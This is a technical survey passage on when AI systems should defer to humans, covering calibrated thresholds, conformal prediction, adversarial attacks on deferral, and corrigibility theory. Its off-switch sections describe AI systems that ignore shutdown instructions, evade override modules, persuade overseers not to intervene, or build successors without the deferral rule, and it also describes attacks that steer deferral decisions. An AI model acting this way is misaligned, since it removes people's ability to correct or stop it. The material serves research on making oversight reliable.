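Thresholds also failed when Shen moved them between tasks. For five models, Shen set a threshold on ARC-Challenge to limit risk to 20% and used it on TruthfulQA. All five exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B answered 95.9% of the questions and got almost half of those wrong. Adjusting the confidence scale separately for each task reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but made no real difference for Llama3.1-8B and caused Gemma3-4B to answer no questions.

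### Why recalibration does not improve the trade-off

Recalibration adjusts the raw confidence with a formula so that it matches the observed accuracy more closely. Shen sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Like selective risk, this error has to be estimated for each population.

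Recalibration can greatly reduce this error. Platt scaling, which converts confidence to log-odds and fits a slope and an offset, reduced it from 68.7% to 3.0% for Gemma3-1B on ARC-Challenge. But the model answered only 25.5% of the questions correctly, its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and it received no threshold.

Shen's proof shows why better calibration didn't help here. Suppose recalibration replaces each raw confidence c with g(c), where g is a strictly increasing function. For a threshold t = g(s), g(c) is at least t exactly when c is at least s, so the system acts on the same cases with threshold t on the new scale as with threshold s on the old one. Coverage and risk depend only on which cases the system acts on, so recalibration doesn't change which combinations of the two are achievable.

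Suppose a model gives three answers with confidences of 95%, 90% and 80%, and the first is wrong. Recalibration might change the confidences to 70%, 60% and 40%. Any threshold that lets the system act on at least one of these answers still lets it act on the wrong one, because that answer still has the highest confidence.

By the same argument, an engineer can fit Platt scaling and certify the threshold on the same 200 questions, provided the fitted slope is positive, as it was for all 22 pairs. The argument does not apply to isotonic regression, which fits a step function and so maps some different confidences to the same value. In Shen's study, this reduced the average number of confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

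Temperature scaling also cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time, its calibration error after scaling is therefore at least 50% minus its accuracy. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, this minimum is 27.6% and the measured error was 28.3%. Shen reports that eight model-dataset pairs came within one percentage point of the minimum, although three of them were 1.5 to 3 points above it according to the published accuracies.

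*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that recalibrating confidence scores with an increasing formula does little to close the gap to a perfect selective classifier. It attributes part of that gap to ranking errors, which temperature scaling doesn't fix. A designer who wants fewer errors at the same coverage therefore needs a more accurate model or a signal that ranks cases differently. Recalibration is still useful because it lets the designer read a threshold as a target accuracy for the population used to fit the recalibration.

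### Conformal prediction as a reason to ask

A gate based on one confidence value shows the human that the system is unsure, but not which answers it is choosing between. Conformal prediction produces a set of plausible answers, and the system can ask for help whenever the set has more than one member. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots that plan with a language model.

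Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot's language model proposes four actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. Before deployment, the engineers collect 400 scenarios in which they know the right action. They score each scenario as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the right action. For a failure limit of 15%, they take the 341st smallest score.

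If that score is 0.7, the set for a new scenario contains every action with a probability of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.45 and the metal one 0.40, both are in the set, so the robot asks. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.80, it is the only option in the set, so the robot acts.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new scenario's score among the old ones. If the new scenario comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions. The probability that it is no higher than the 341st-lowest old score is therefore at least 341/401, or 85.04%. In that case the right action is in the set, and either the robot carries it out or the human selects it. The guarantee holds regardless of how accurate the model's probabilities are.

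The 85% success rate is an average over possible calibration samples, so a particular sample may give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues wanted a 99% probability that the sample they drew would keep the failure rate within the 15% limit. With 400 scenarios, this requires calibrating for a failure rate of about 11%.

Tasks with several steps need another change, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability assigned to the right action at any step, so the guarantee covers the entire sequence.

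In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. Against a target of 75%, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 41% and 38% without help. This kind of certificate can therefore cover uncertainty about what the human wants, as long as the calibration scenarios record those preferences. However, the robot asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so it rarely finished a task alone.

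In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, the robot planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. A poor uncertainty signal does not break the guarantee here, but it makes the robot ask for help more often. When the team replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain option letters, planning success stayed at 87% in a test without the robot, while the rate of asking for help rose from 67% to 86%.

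The guarantee limits the failure rate across all cases, which is weaker than limiting the error rate when the system acts alone. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of cases. If all the permitted failures (15% of cases) happened there, it would be wrong 45% of the time when it acted alone. A Clopper-Pearson certificate limits this error rate directly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also aims to limit it, with a bound that depends on how stable the chosen threshold is when the data change slightly.

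The guarantee also depends on the human answering correctly, which Ren and colleagues assume and acknowledge as a limitation. If a person chose wrongly 5% of the time when asked, and the robot asked in 67% of cases, failures could rise by about 3.4 percentage points. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) considers several human experts with different weaknesses. Its system accepts a label if it is the only one in the prediction set. Otherwise, it selects an expert using records of which labels each expert tends to confuse.

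Later work extends these guarantees to larger systems built from language models. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) applies the act-or-defer choice to several models that deliberate together. The certificate in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* covers a whole pipeline that generates answers, translates them into a formal language and searches for proofs. It holds only if the pipeline stays frozen, so changing the model or another component would require a new certificate.

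### When the cases change

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they stop holding when future cases differ from the calibration cases, as happened with the mammography threshold in the British clinics. Shen describes the certificate as void under this kind of distribution shift.

One response is to weight the calibration cases so that they resemble the new population. Suppose 90% of the retained calibration cases come from an old scanner with a 2% error rate and 10% come from a new scanner with a 10% error rate, so the overall risk is 2.8%. If the new scanner will supply half of the retained cases after deployment, each of its calibration cases should count 5 times and each of the others 0.56 times, which gives a weighted risk of 6%.

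Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In this example, 1,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), which derives a risk bound of this kind, notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that a finite-sample guarantee for a threshold chosen from the data would also require controlling errors in the weights and in the choice of threshold. The method cannot help if no calibration case came from the new scanner.

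Weighted methods also do not yet fit deferral well. According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), existing extensions to changing data do not cover selective systems, in which the set of accepted cases depends on the threshold. The paper's own certificate jointly bounds the error rate on accepted cases and the acceptance rate, so it would also reveal a system that defers too often. However, the paper does not claim that the certificate is robust to shift. For now, the safest response to a known change is to label a fresh sample and certify the threshold again.

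### Attacks on the deferral decision

A low average risk offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose inputs that are rare in the calibration sample. In systems that learn to defer, the attacker can also try to change who decides. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialist paid per case whose accomplice slightly alters inputs so that the system sends the specialist more cases.

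They tested such attacks on small photographs in 100 classes, with a trained model and three simulated experts, one of them weak. Accuracy with an existing deferral method fell from 72.8% without an attack to 17.2% under a general attack and 13.4% under one that steered cases to the weak expert. Their training method, SARD, penalises changes in the deferral scores when the input changes slightly. Its accuracy was 49.8% and 64.8% under the same two attacks, but 67.0% without an attack, lower than the existing method's 72.8%.

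*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to systems that learn to predict and to defer at the same time. An attacker can make such a system give a wrong answer and also stop it from deferring.

The theorems in both papers are consistency results, so they do not certify that a particular trained system resists every small change to a particular input. Such results can be loose in practice even without attacks. For an ordinary deferral loss with costs between 0 and 1, the 2026 paper on expert-conditional advice by Montreuil and colleagues proves that if the training loss is within u of its best possible value, the expected cost of the decisions is within 2√u of its own best value. If u is 0.01, this bound allows an expected cost 0.2 above the minimum, and nobody knows u exactly for a real network.

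An engineer could get a stronger result by combining a verifier with the Clopper-Pearson bound. For each held-out case, the verifier tries to prove that no input within a distance ε makes the system act on a wrong answer, and the engineer counts every counterexample or timeout as a failure. If the proof succeeds for all of 59 random cases, the engineer can be 95% confident that an attacker could cause such an error in fewer than 5% of future cases. This guarantee covers an attacker who can alter ordinary cases by up to ε, but not one who can submit entirely new inputs.

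## Agents whose deference follows from their design

Verifiers and sampling methods check whether a finished system defers. A designer can instead choose a decision rule and prove that any agent following it will defer under stated conditions. The designer then does not have to describe unfamiliar inputs in advance, but the proof depends on assumptions about the agent's beliefs.

### The off-switch game

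*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims for the best outcome for a human but does not know exactly how much the human values each outcome. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6·10 − 0.4·10 = 2. If the human knows the action's value and never makes a mistake, she allows it only when it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 0.6·10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by deferring, which is the expected loss the human prevents.

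Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the other two moves. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, because the human's choice carries information about the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

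If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6·(1 − e)·10 − 0.4·e·10 = 6 − 10e. This equals 2 when e is 0.4, so deferring is worse than acting on the robot's best guess once the human errs more than 40% of the time. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, deferring is better if the human is wrong less often than the robot's best guess. This is essentially the rule that Mozannar and Sontag derived for classifiers.

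A more confident robot therefore has less reason to defer. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it gains nothing by asking a human who errs 10% of the time. If it is certain, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. Not deferring can be the right behaviour. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

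They also model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Let π(u) be the probability that the human allows an action worth u, and let π′ be its slope. If the robot's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ²·E[π′(u)] − |μ|·P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if the human overruled the robot at random.

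A robot made as uncertain as possible would be useless. In the numerical examples, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn more about the action only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

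Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two robots that can each ask for supervision. The robots are unsure whether each has a single best action or whether its best action depends on what the other does, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs, a robot becomes more inclined to ask for supervision as the human becomes less rational, whereas a robot on its own becomes less inclined.

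### When the prior is wrong

The theorem about the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Suppose a programming error makes the robot in the example certain that the action is worth +10, when the action's true expected value is only 2. The robot calculates a value of 10 for acting and 10·(1 − e) for waiting, so it bypasses any human who ever makes mistakes.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a system can ignore a human's instructions even when it is uncertain what the human wants. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 to the human in half of cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. The system is still uncertain which case it is in, but it expects at least 2 from the risky action either way, so it ignores the human's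 recommendation, including an instruction to shut down.

The sign error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which contributes -2.5 to the game's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. If the system instead had to obey a shutdown instruction, the human could recommend the safe action and switch the system off whenever it chose the risky one. The outcome would then be worth 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

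Hard-coding obedience fails if the system can avoid the situation in which the off switch works. A faulty system that expects a large reward from continuing would prefer to avoid it. A designer could reward the system for shutting down, but a large reward would make a correctly programmed system shut down too. If the reward exactly matched what the system would lose by shutting down, even a slight advantage or disadvantage to avoiding the switch would determine whether the system avoided it.

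Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module of verified code, not on the whole prior and reward function being free of errors. Such a module resembles a deferral gate in ordinary code, which is easy to check by reading. It is harder to ensure that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove or evade the module.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that almost any goal that an agent treats as settled gives it an incentive to prevent human override, because an override could stop it from reaching that goal. A correctly specified goal of human welfare would rule out harming people, but not persuading the few people who control the override never to use it.

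### How Golden Handcuffs works

The off-switch game has one decision and a known set of possible outcomes. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, preprint, April 2026) describes an agent designed for long interactions with an environment it does not know. The agent hands control to a mentor when its own forecast becomes too poor.

The agent starts with many possible models of its environment, each with a prior weight. After every step, it shifts weight towards the models that predicted its observations better. It uses the weighted models to forecast a plan's value, which is a weighted average of expected future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ below 1, such as 0.99.

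Actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the prior includes models in which the reward can drop to −L, where L is a large number. The agent never experiences this loss. After a long run of good rewards, it has little left to gain and, according to some of its models, a great deal to lose by trying something new. At each step:

1. The agent calculates the highest value it can expect from any plan.
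2. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. With a small probability that shrinks over time, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a longer period, so that it can learn from what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the action that its models favour.

A lower forecast value thus signals more uncertainty, and the agent defers when the value falls to −1. Suppose the agent gives probability q to a future in which every reward is −L. Rewards in any other future are at most 1, so the forecast value is at most 1 − (L + 1)·q. With L = 999, the agent defers whenever q reaches 0.2%. A gamble with known odds between rewards of 0 and 1 does not trigger deferral, so the rule responds to epistemic uncertainty and not to chance alone.

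The mentors can be people or trusted programs. They need to know a safe action, but they don't have to recognise every dangerous one.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on the agent's regret, measured here against the best mentor. The number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of that mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps, so the share of such steps tends to 0 as T grows.

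The proof gives little assurance over a realistic period. One term in its bound on the total squared shortfall is 6·(L + 1)²·T^(2/3). Since the shortfall at any step is at most 1, the total after T steps cannot exceed T. With L = 999, the bound exceeds T until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not show that it will.

The mentors' workload also falls slowly under the schedule in the proof. With γ = 0.99, the random handovers alone would put mentors in control for about 70% of steps around step one million, and about 26% around step one billion. Deferrals triggered by a low value are different, because their expected total is finite. It is at most

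(L/(1 − γ))·ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. This works as a cap on needless deferral, though a loose one. If L is 999, γ is 0.99 and w is 2^(−1000), the cap is about 69 million deferrals.

The safety theorem uses a universal prior, which includes every environment that a computer program can simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the agent runs a chemical plant and has never opened a certain valve. One model in the prior fits all the agent's experience so far but predicts that opening the valve leads to a reward of −L forever. If this model has enough weight, opening the valve would bring the agent's forecast value to −1 or below.

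The agent's own planner acts only when its best option has a value above −1. Opening the valve does not meet this condition, so the planner never opens it first. If the valve opens for some other reason, the value is low enough that control passes immediately to a mentor, who could shut the agent down.

The model's weight depends on the event. If the shortest program that recognises the event has K bits, the theorem guarantees this protection when L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant that depends on the programming language used to write the models. Each extra bit in the event's description therefore doubles the L required. An L of 999 covers at most 9 bits, even if C were 0, and a useful description of a catastrophe would surely be longer. But raising L weakens the performance bound, which grows with L². The protection also fades if mentors cause the event repeatedly, because the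 event is then no longer new.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed this agent's predecessor, which judges plans by pessimistic models of the world instead of adding an imagined loss to the rewards and has a more complicated rule for asking the mentor. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, the earlier proof shows that the agent eventually matches one mentor but not how quickly, and the safety bound in that proof depends on the environment's complexity.

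### Assumptions behind Golden Handcuffs

The theorems require the prior to give the true environment a positive weight. A universal prior does this for every environment that a program can simulate, which makes Carey's objection less serious here. But it also makes the agent incomputable, because no program can carry out the exact calculation over all these models. Cohen and Hutter showed how to restrict the prior to defend against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. An engineer would have to use an approximation, which the theorems do not cover.

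The guarantee also depends on how safely the mentors act. It rules out the agent causing a bad event before a mentor does, so it offers no protection if a mentor causes the event first. The agent's earlier actions may leave a mentor in a situation where even a careful person would have trouble finding a safe action.

The agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it will not produce the result of a new medical treatment if no mentor can achieve that result and a short program can recognise it. Another unsolved problem that Ebtekar and Cohen name is that the agent might build a successor that lacks the deferral rule. A mentor who took control of the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor.

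### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also a preprint, makes deference a goal in itself. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet a standard set of conditions for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. The proposed agent therefore has five separate utility functions, called heads, in order of priority:

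1. Deference, which rewards waiting for the human's approval.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Performing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the heads, with weights far enough apart that the task cannot outweigh safety. For example, suppose deference has a weight of 1, the task has a weight of 0.01 and task utility lies between −10 and 10. Acting without approval changes the deference head from +1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 2, while the task head can raise it by at most 0.2. The proof also requires the weight on deference to be large enough to outweigh possible gains from lying or from larger side effects.

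In the one-step version, the best policy is to wait for approval after every observation. This is stronger than deferral under uncertainty, because the agent asks for approval even when the outcome is certain, but it also means that the agent's coverage is zero. Waiting for approval does not ensure good results, since a careless human could approve harmful actions. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the evidence suggests the action would do more harm than good.

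A real system would have to learn the heads from data. For one step, Nayebi bounds the probability that the learned agent acts without approval, lies or takes a harmful irreversible action:

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)·(planning error + 4·model error)

The three Δs are safety margins that follow from the weights. If each margin is 1 and both errors are 0.01, the bound is 3·0.05, or 15%.

The abstract describes the model error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. Testing can estimate an average error, but bounding the largest error requires a proof about the learned heads, so the concrete network still has to be checked.

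The theorem for many steps can apply only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, meaning that a reward one step ahead counts for less than a ninth of the same reward now. Most planning agents look much further ahead. The limit follows from the theorem's requirement that every margin exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes the weights of all four safety heads. That sum is more than four times the weight of the fourth head, but the margin for side effects is always smaller than that weight. The failure bound also grows quickly with the number of steps, and at γ = 0.1, five steps multiply it by 11,111.

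### Limits on verifying arbitrary agents

Nayebi also considers agents that someone else has modified, and proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem: no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing while it runs P, then violates corrigibility if P stops. A program that could check every agent for violations would therefore also determine whether P stops, so it cannot exist.

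This result applies to arbitrary agents over unlimited time. It does not rule out deciding a property of one fixed ReLU network on a bounded set of inputs, or proving that one particular agent is safe.

Nayebi claims that checking becomes tractable over a limited number of steps, because a randomised program could decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly 0. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the difficulty of 3-SAT. Consider an agent that picks random truth values for a 3-SAT problem and misbehaves only if they make every clause true. Its probability of misbehaving is 0 exactly when the problem has no solution, so a fast check would also solve 3-SAT quickly. An audit by sampling can realistically show only that the probability is small, as a Clopper-Pearson bound does.

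### From the ideal agent to a learned one

An engineer who wanted to build something like Golden Handcuffs would train a network to approximate the ideal agent's predictions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines how errors in such a network affect its deferral decisions. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs.

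Suwandi defines the training error η as the learned predictor's average log loss over an episode, in bits, minus that of the ideal predictor. Log loss is high when a predictor gives a low probability to what actually happens. The average is over episodes generated by the policy that collected the training data, but the deployed agent chooses its own actions and may reach situations that were rare in those episodes. If κ is the largest ratio between how often the deployed policy reaches a situation and how often the training policy did, the error in deployment is at most κ·η. For example, if the training policy took a certain action in 1% of episodes and the deployed agent always takes it, κ is 100, and a training error of 0.001 bits can become 0.1 bits.

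A planner makes this worse because it searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, which favors plans that lead to situations where the network overestimates value. These may be the situations with the least training data.

The bound on the error can be even looser in rare environments. Suppose the deployed agent is in an environment with a prior weight of 1/1,000. If its observations have already identified that environment, the bound can grow by another factor of 1,000, to 100 bits in this example. If the observations so far would be equally likely in every environment, the extra factor disappears. Suwandi proves that a universal prior contains infinitely many environments in which some predictor that meets the limit on training error incurs the combined penalty, up to a constant factor, so no proof can remove the penalty without further assumptions about the predictor.

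### A margin that preserves the decision

A prediction error changes a deferral decision only if it moves the forecast value across the threshold. The probabilities that the two predictors give to any set of outcomes differ by at most b = √(0.347·κ·η), which is 0.19 when κ·η is 0.1 bits. If κ is infinite because the deployed policy can reach situations absent from training, Suwandi restricts κ to the well-covered situations and adds the probability of reaching any others.

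If returns lie between −L and 1, the forecast values differ by at most (L + 1)·b. Both agents therefore make the same deferral decision whenever the ideal value is further from the threshold than (L + 1)·b plus an allowance for imperfect planning.

For example, suppose L is 9, b is 0.05 and planning is exact. The two agents' values can then differ by up to 0.5. With a threshold of −1, the ideal agent defers if its value is −1.2, but the learned agent might calculate −0.8 and act. To prevent this, the designer can raise the learned agent's threshold to −0.5. It then defers whenever the ideal agent would, but also in some cases where the ideal agent would act.

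The large L that protects the ideal agent makes the learned agent harder to certify. With L = 999, b must be below 0.001 to keep the error in value below 1. If κ is 100, the training error must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per episode. Because b must also cover every plan the agent considers, one option with poor training coverage can make the bound useless. Suwandi cautions that this doesn't prove that a larger L makes a real agent less safe, since L also changes the values and how far they lie from the threshold.

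Deferral is often most important after something unusual has happened. If a history h occurs with probability p during training, the error from that point on can be as large as η/p. Suwandi gives a two-round example in which a rare signal occurs with probability p. After the signal, one outcome is guaranteed, but the learned predictor gives it a probability of only one half. The predictor is correct everywhere else, so its training error is p bits. As the signal becomes rarer, the training error approaches 0, but the error after the signal remains one bit. There is no guarantee for a history that never occurs in training.

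### The same deferrals but different safety

The learned agent can be less safe than the ideal one even if both defer in exactly the same cases. Suwandi proves this with two equally likely environments and two actions. In the first environment, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The ideal agent values both actions at 0.5 and always chooses A in a tie. The learned agent overestimates B very slightly, so it chooses B.

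Both agents would defer only if the best value were 0 or lower, so neither defers. Suppose a reward of 0 is a failure. In the first environment, the ideal agent never fails and the learned agent always does, although its training error can be arbitrarily close to 0. In the second environment, the results are reversed, so the two agents are equally good on average. But proving that the ideal agent is safe in the first environment, and that the two agents always defer in the same cases, would not prove that the learned agent is safe there.

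The example does not contradict the safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs, which also covers the actions the ideal agent takes between deferrals. An approximate version would need its own proof about those actions. It would also need to extend Suwandi's results from fixed-length episodes to an interaction without a fixed end.

No one can measure η against a universal prior either, because the calculation requires the loss of the ideal predictor, which no program can compute exactly. For a finite set of environments with known probabilities, a program can calculate the ideal values and the coverage exactly and approximate η as closely as needed. Suwandi suggests using such small test cases to measure how close trained predictors come to the worst-case errors.

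## Verifying the handover in a running system

A system can defer in exactly the right cases and still cause harm, because a deferral is only a signal. The outcome is safe only if a person receives the signal, has time to respond, and decides better than the system would have. These conditions don't follow from the network's weights, so a proof about the handover must also cover the human and the vehicle or process that the system controls.

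Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second and its network cannot determine whether the lane ahead is closed. If the driver needs six seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, the car covers 150 metres in that time, so the alert must come while at least 150 metres of safe travel remain. If the uncertainty signal crosses the threshold only 100 metres before the closure, the gate works correctly, but the car reaches the closure two seconds before the driver is ready. The signal claim in the specification therefore needs a deadline as well as a threshold.

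### A state machine for the whole loop

The usual method is to model the vehicle, the network and the human together as a probabilistic state machine. Each state records facts such as the distance to the obstacle, whether the system has deferred and whether the driver is attentive. Each transition has a probability, such as the probability that the network misreads the road or that the driver responds within the next second. If these probabilities depend only on the current state, the machine is a discrete-time Markov chain. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, then computes the chance of ever reaching a state that the engineer has marked as harmful.

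Suppose the network makes an error in 1% of steps and any error causes harm. The chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A run-time guard checks each input during operation and blocks the network's output if the check fails. If a guard catches nine in ten errors, the rate of uncaught errors is 0.1% per step, and the chance of harm in 100 steps falls to about 10%.

These figures assume that errors are independent, which they rarely are. A camera takes many consecutive images in the same fog or against the same low sun, so a network that misreads one image will probably misread the next. Suppose the network is always wrong on the 1% of journeys that have fog and always right on the others. Its error rate is still 1% per step, but the chance of at least one error in a journey of 100 steps is now 1% instead of 63%.

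Assuming that errors are independent can also make the system look too safe. If the controller can correct isolated errors and only three in a row cause harm, the chance of harm is about 0.01% if errors are independent and 1% with the fog. The guard's errors may cluster too, so a guard that catches nine in ten errors on average could miss all of them in one kind of weather. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by giving each environmental condition its own error model, which requires representative test images from every condition.

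### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental Boeing system in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre-line of a taxiway. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft is in a harmful state if it is more than 8 metres from the centre-line or turned by more than 35 degrees.

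Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network outputs each position or heading for each true one. They calculated it from 11,108 test images. When the aircraft was heading straight, for example, the network classified its heading correctly in 67.5% of the images. The model does not include the network's weights, so its size depends on the number of positions and headings, and PRISM could analyse 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

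The guard uses rules extracted from the network itself. Each rule is a set of conditions on the values of several neurons that tend to hold when the estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images. When it rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot. The guard lowered the probability of both kinds of harm. For an aircraft that starts straight on the centre-line, the published tables imply that the chance of turning too far within two steps falls from about 1% to 0.4%.

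The model treats the ten readings as independent, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if the lens is fogged, ten readings taken in quick succession will probably all fail, and the pilot may have to take over far more often than the model predicts. The analysis covers the probabilities of the two harmful states and of the handover, but not what the pilot does afterwards.

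The confusion matrix is also only an estimate. In 2,101 images of the aircraft turned to one side, the network never classified it as turned to the other, so the model gives this mistake a probability of 0. The Clopper-Pearson method shows only that the probability is below 0.14%, with 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the chance of harm, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data, and the calculation could not cover more than four steps within two hours. They describe their results as an average-case analysis, which assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed.

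*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead analyzes the controller and the vehicle's motion separately from the camera and the network. It uses ordinary model checking to find the conditions that the network's outputs must meet for the system to be safe. Someone must then show that the network meets those conditions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that such work often gives no finite-sample guarantee about the vision component.

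### Controllers designed around the network's errors

An engineer can also use the model to design the controller. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present DeepDECS, a method that runs one or more checks on every input and builds a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results. They used two checks, one that requires a calibrated confidence of at least 0.8 and one that uses a verifier to prove ordinary robustness within a distance of 0.05. The controller receives the results during operation, so the verifier's answer becomes part of the uncertainty signal.

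The first test of the method used a simulated robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. The network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the robot either proceeds or waits and looks again. At least 90% of journeys must be collision-free. On 49,000 test inputs, the network was right 95% of the time when its confidence passed the check and 56% of the time when it did not.

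The published figures are enough to calculate the confidence check's effect at one waypoint. In the model, another agent is nearby 80% of the time, and a nearby agent is on a collision course 25% of the time. A robot that always proceeds therefore collides 20% of the time, which violates the requirement.

Suppose the robot waits whenever the network predicts a collision. The network misses 9.5% of collision courses, so each look leads to a collision with probability 0.8·0.25·0.095, or 1.9%, and to safe travel with probability 66.6%. Otherwise the robot waits and looks again. The eventual chance of a collision is 1.9/(1.9 + 66.6), or 2.8%. If the robot also waits whenever confidence is below 0.8, this chance falls to 1.2%, but the average number of waits rises from 0.46 to 0.81. The calculation assumes that each new look gives an independent prediction, which is doubtful if neither agent has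 moved much.

DeepDECS searches for the best trade-offs between collisions and delay by varying the probability of waiting after each kind of prediction. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because a controller can ignore its result. The proof assumes that the error rates are known, but with limited test data, each extra check divides the data into smaller groups and makes the estimated rates less reliable.

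The other test covers the handover itself. A network uses eye movements, heart rate and other data to classify a driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller then chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts, including no alert. It must keep both the expected risk and the nuisance to the driver below set limits over a 45-minute trip, so it cannot use every alert all the time.

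With both checks, the controller chooses a response for each of 12 combinations of prediction and check results, which allows about 69 billion controllers. A genetic algorithm searched for good ones, and a model checker evaluated the candidates. The checks brought the results closer to those of a controller with perfect perception, and the confidence check helped much more than the robustness check. When the team designed controllers as if the network were always right, none of the predicted results met both limits. Running both checks took 110 milliseconds per prediction, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels less than 3 metres.

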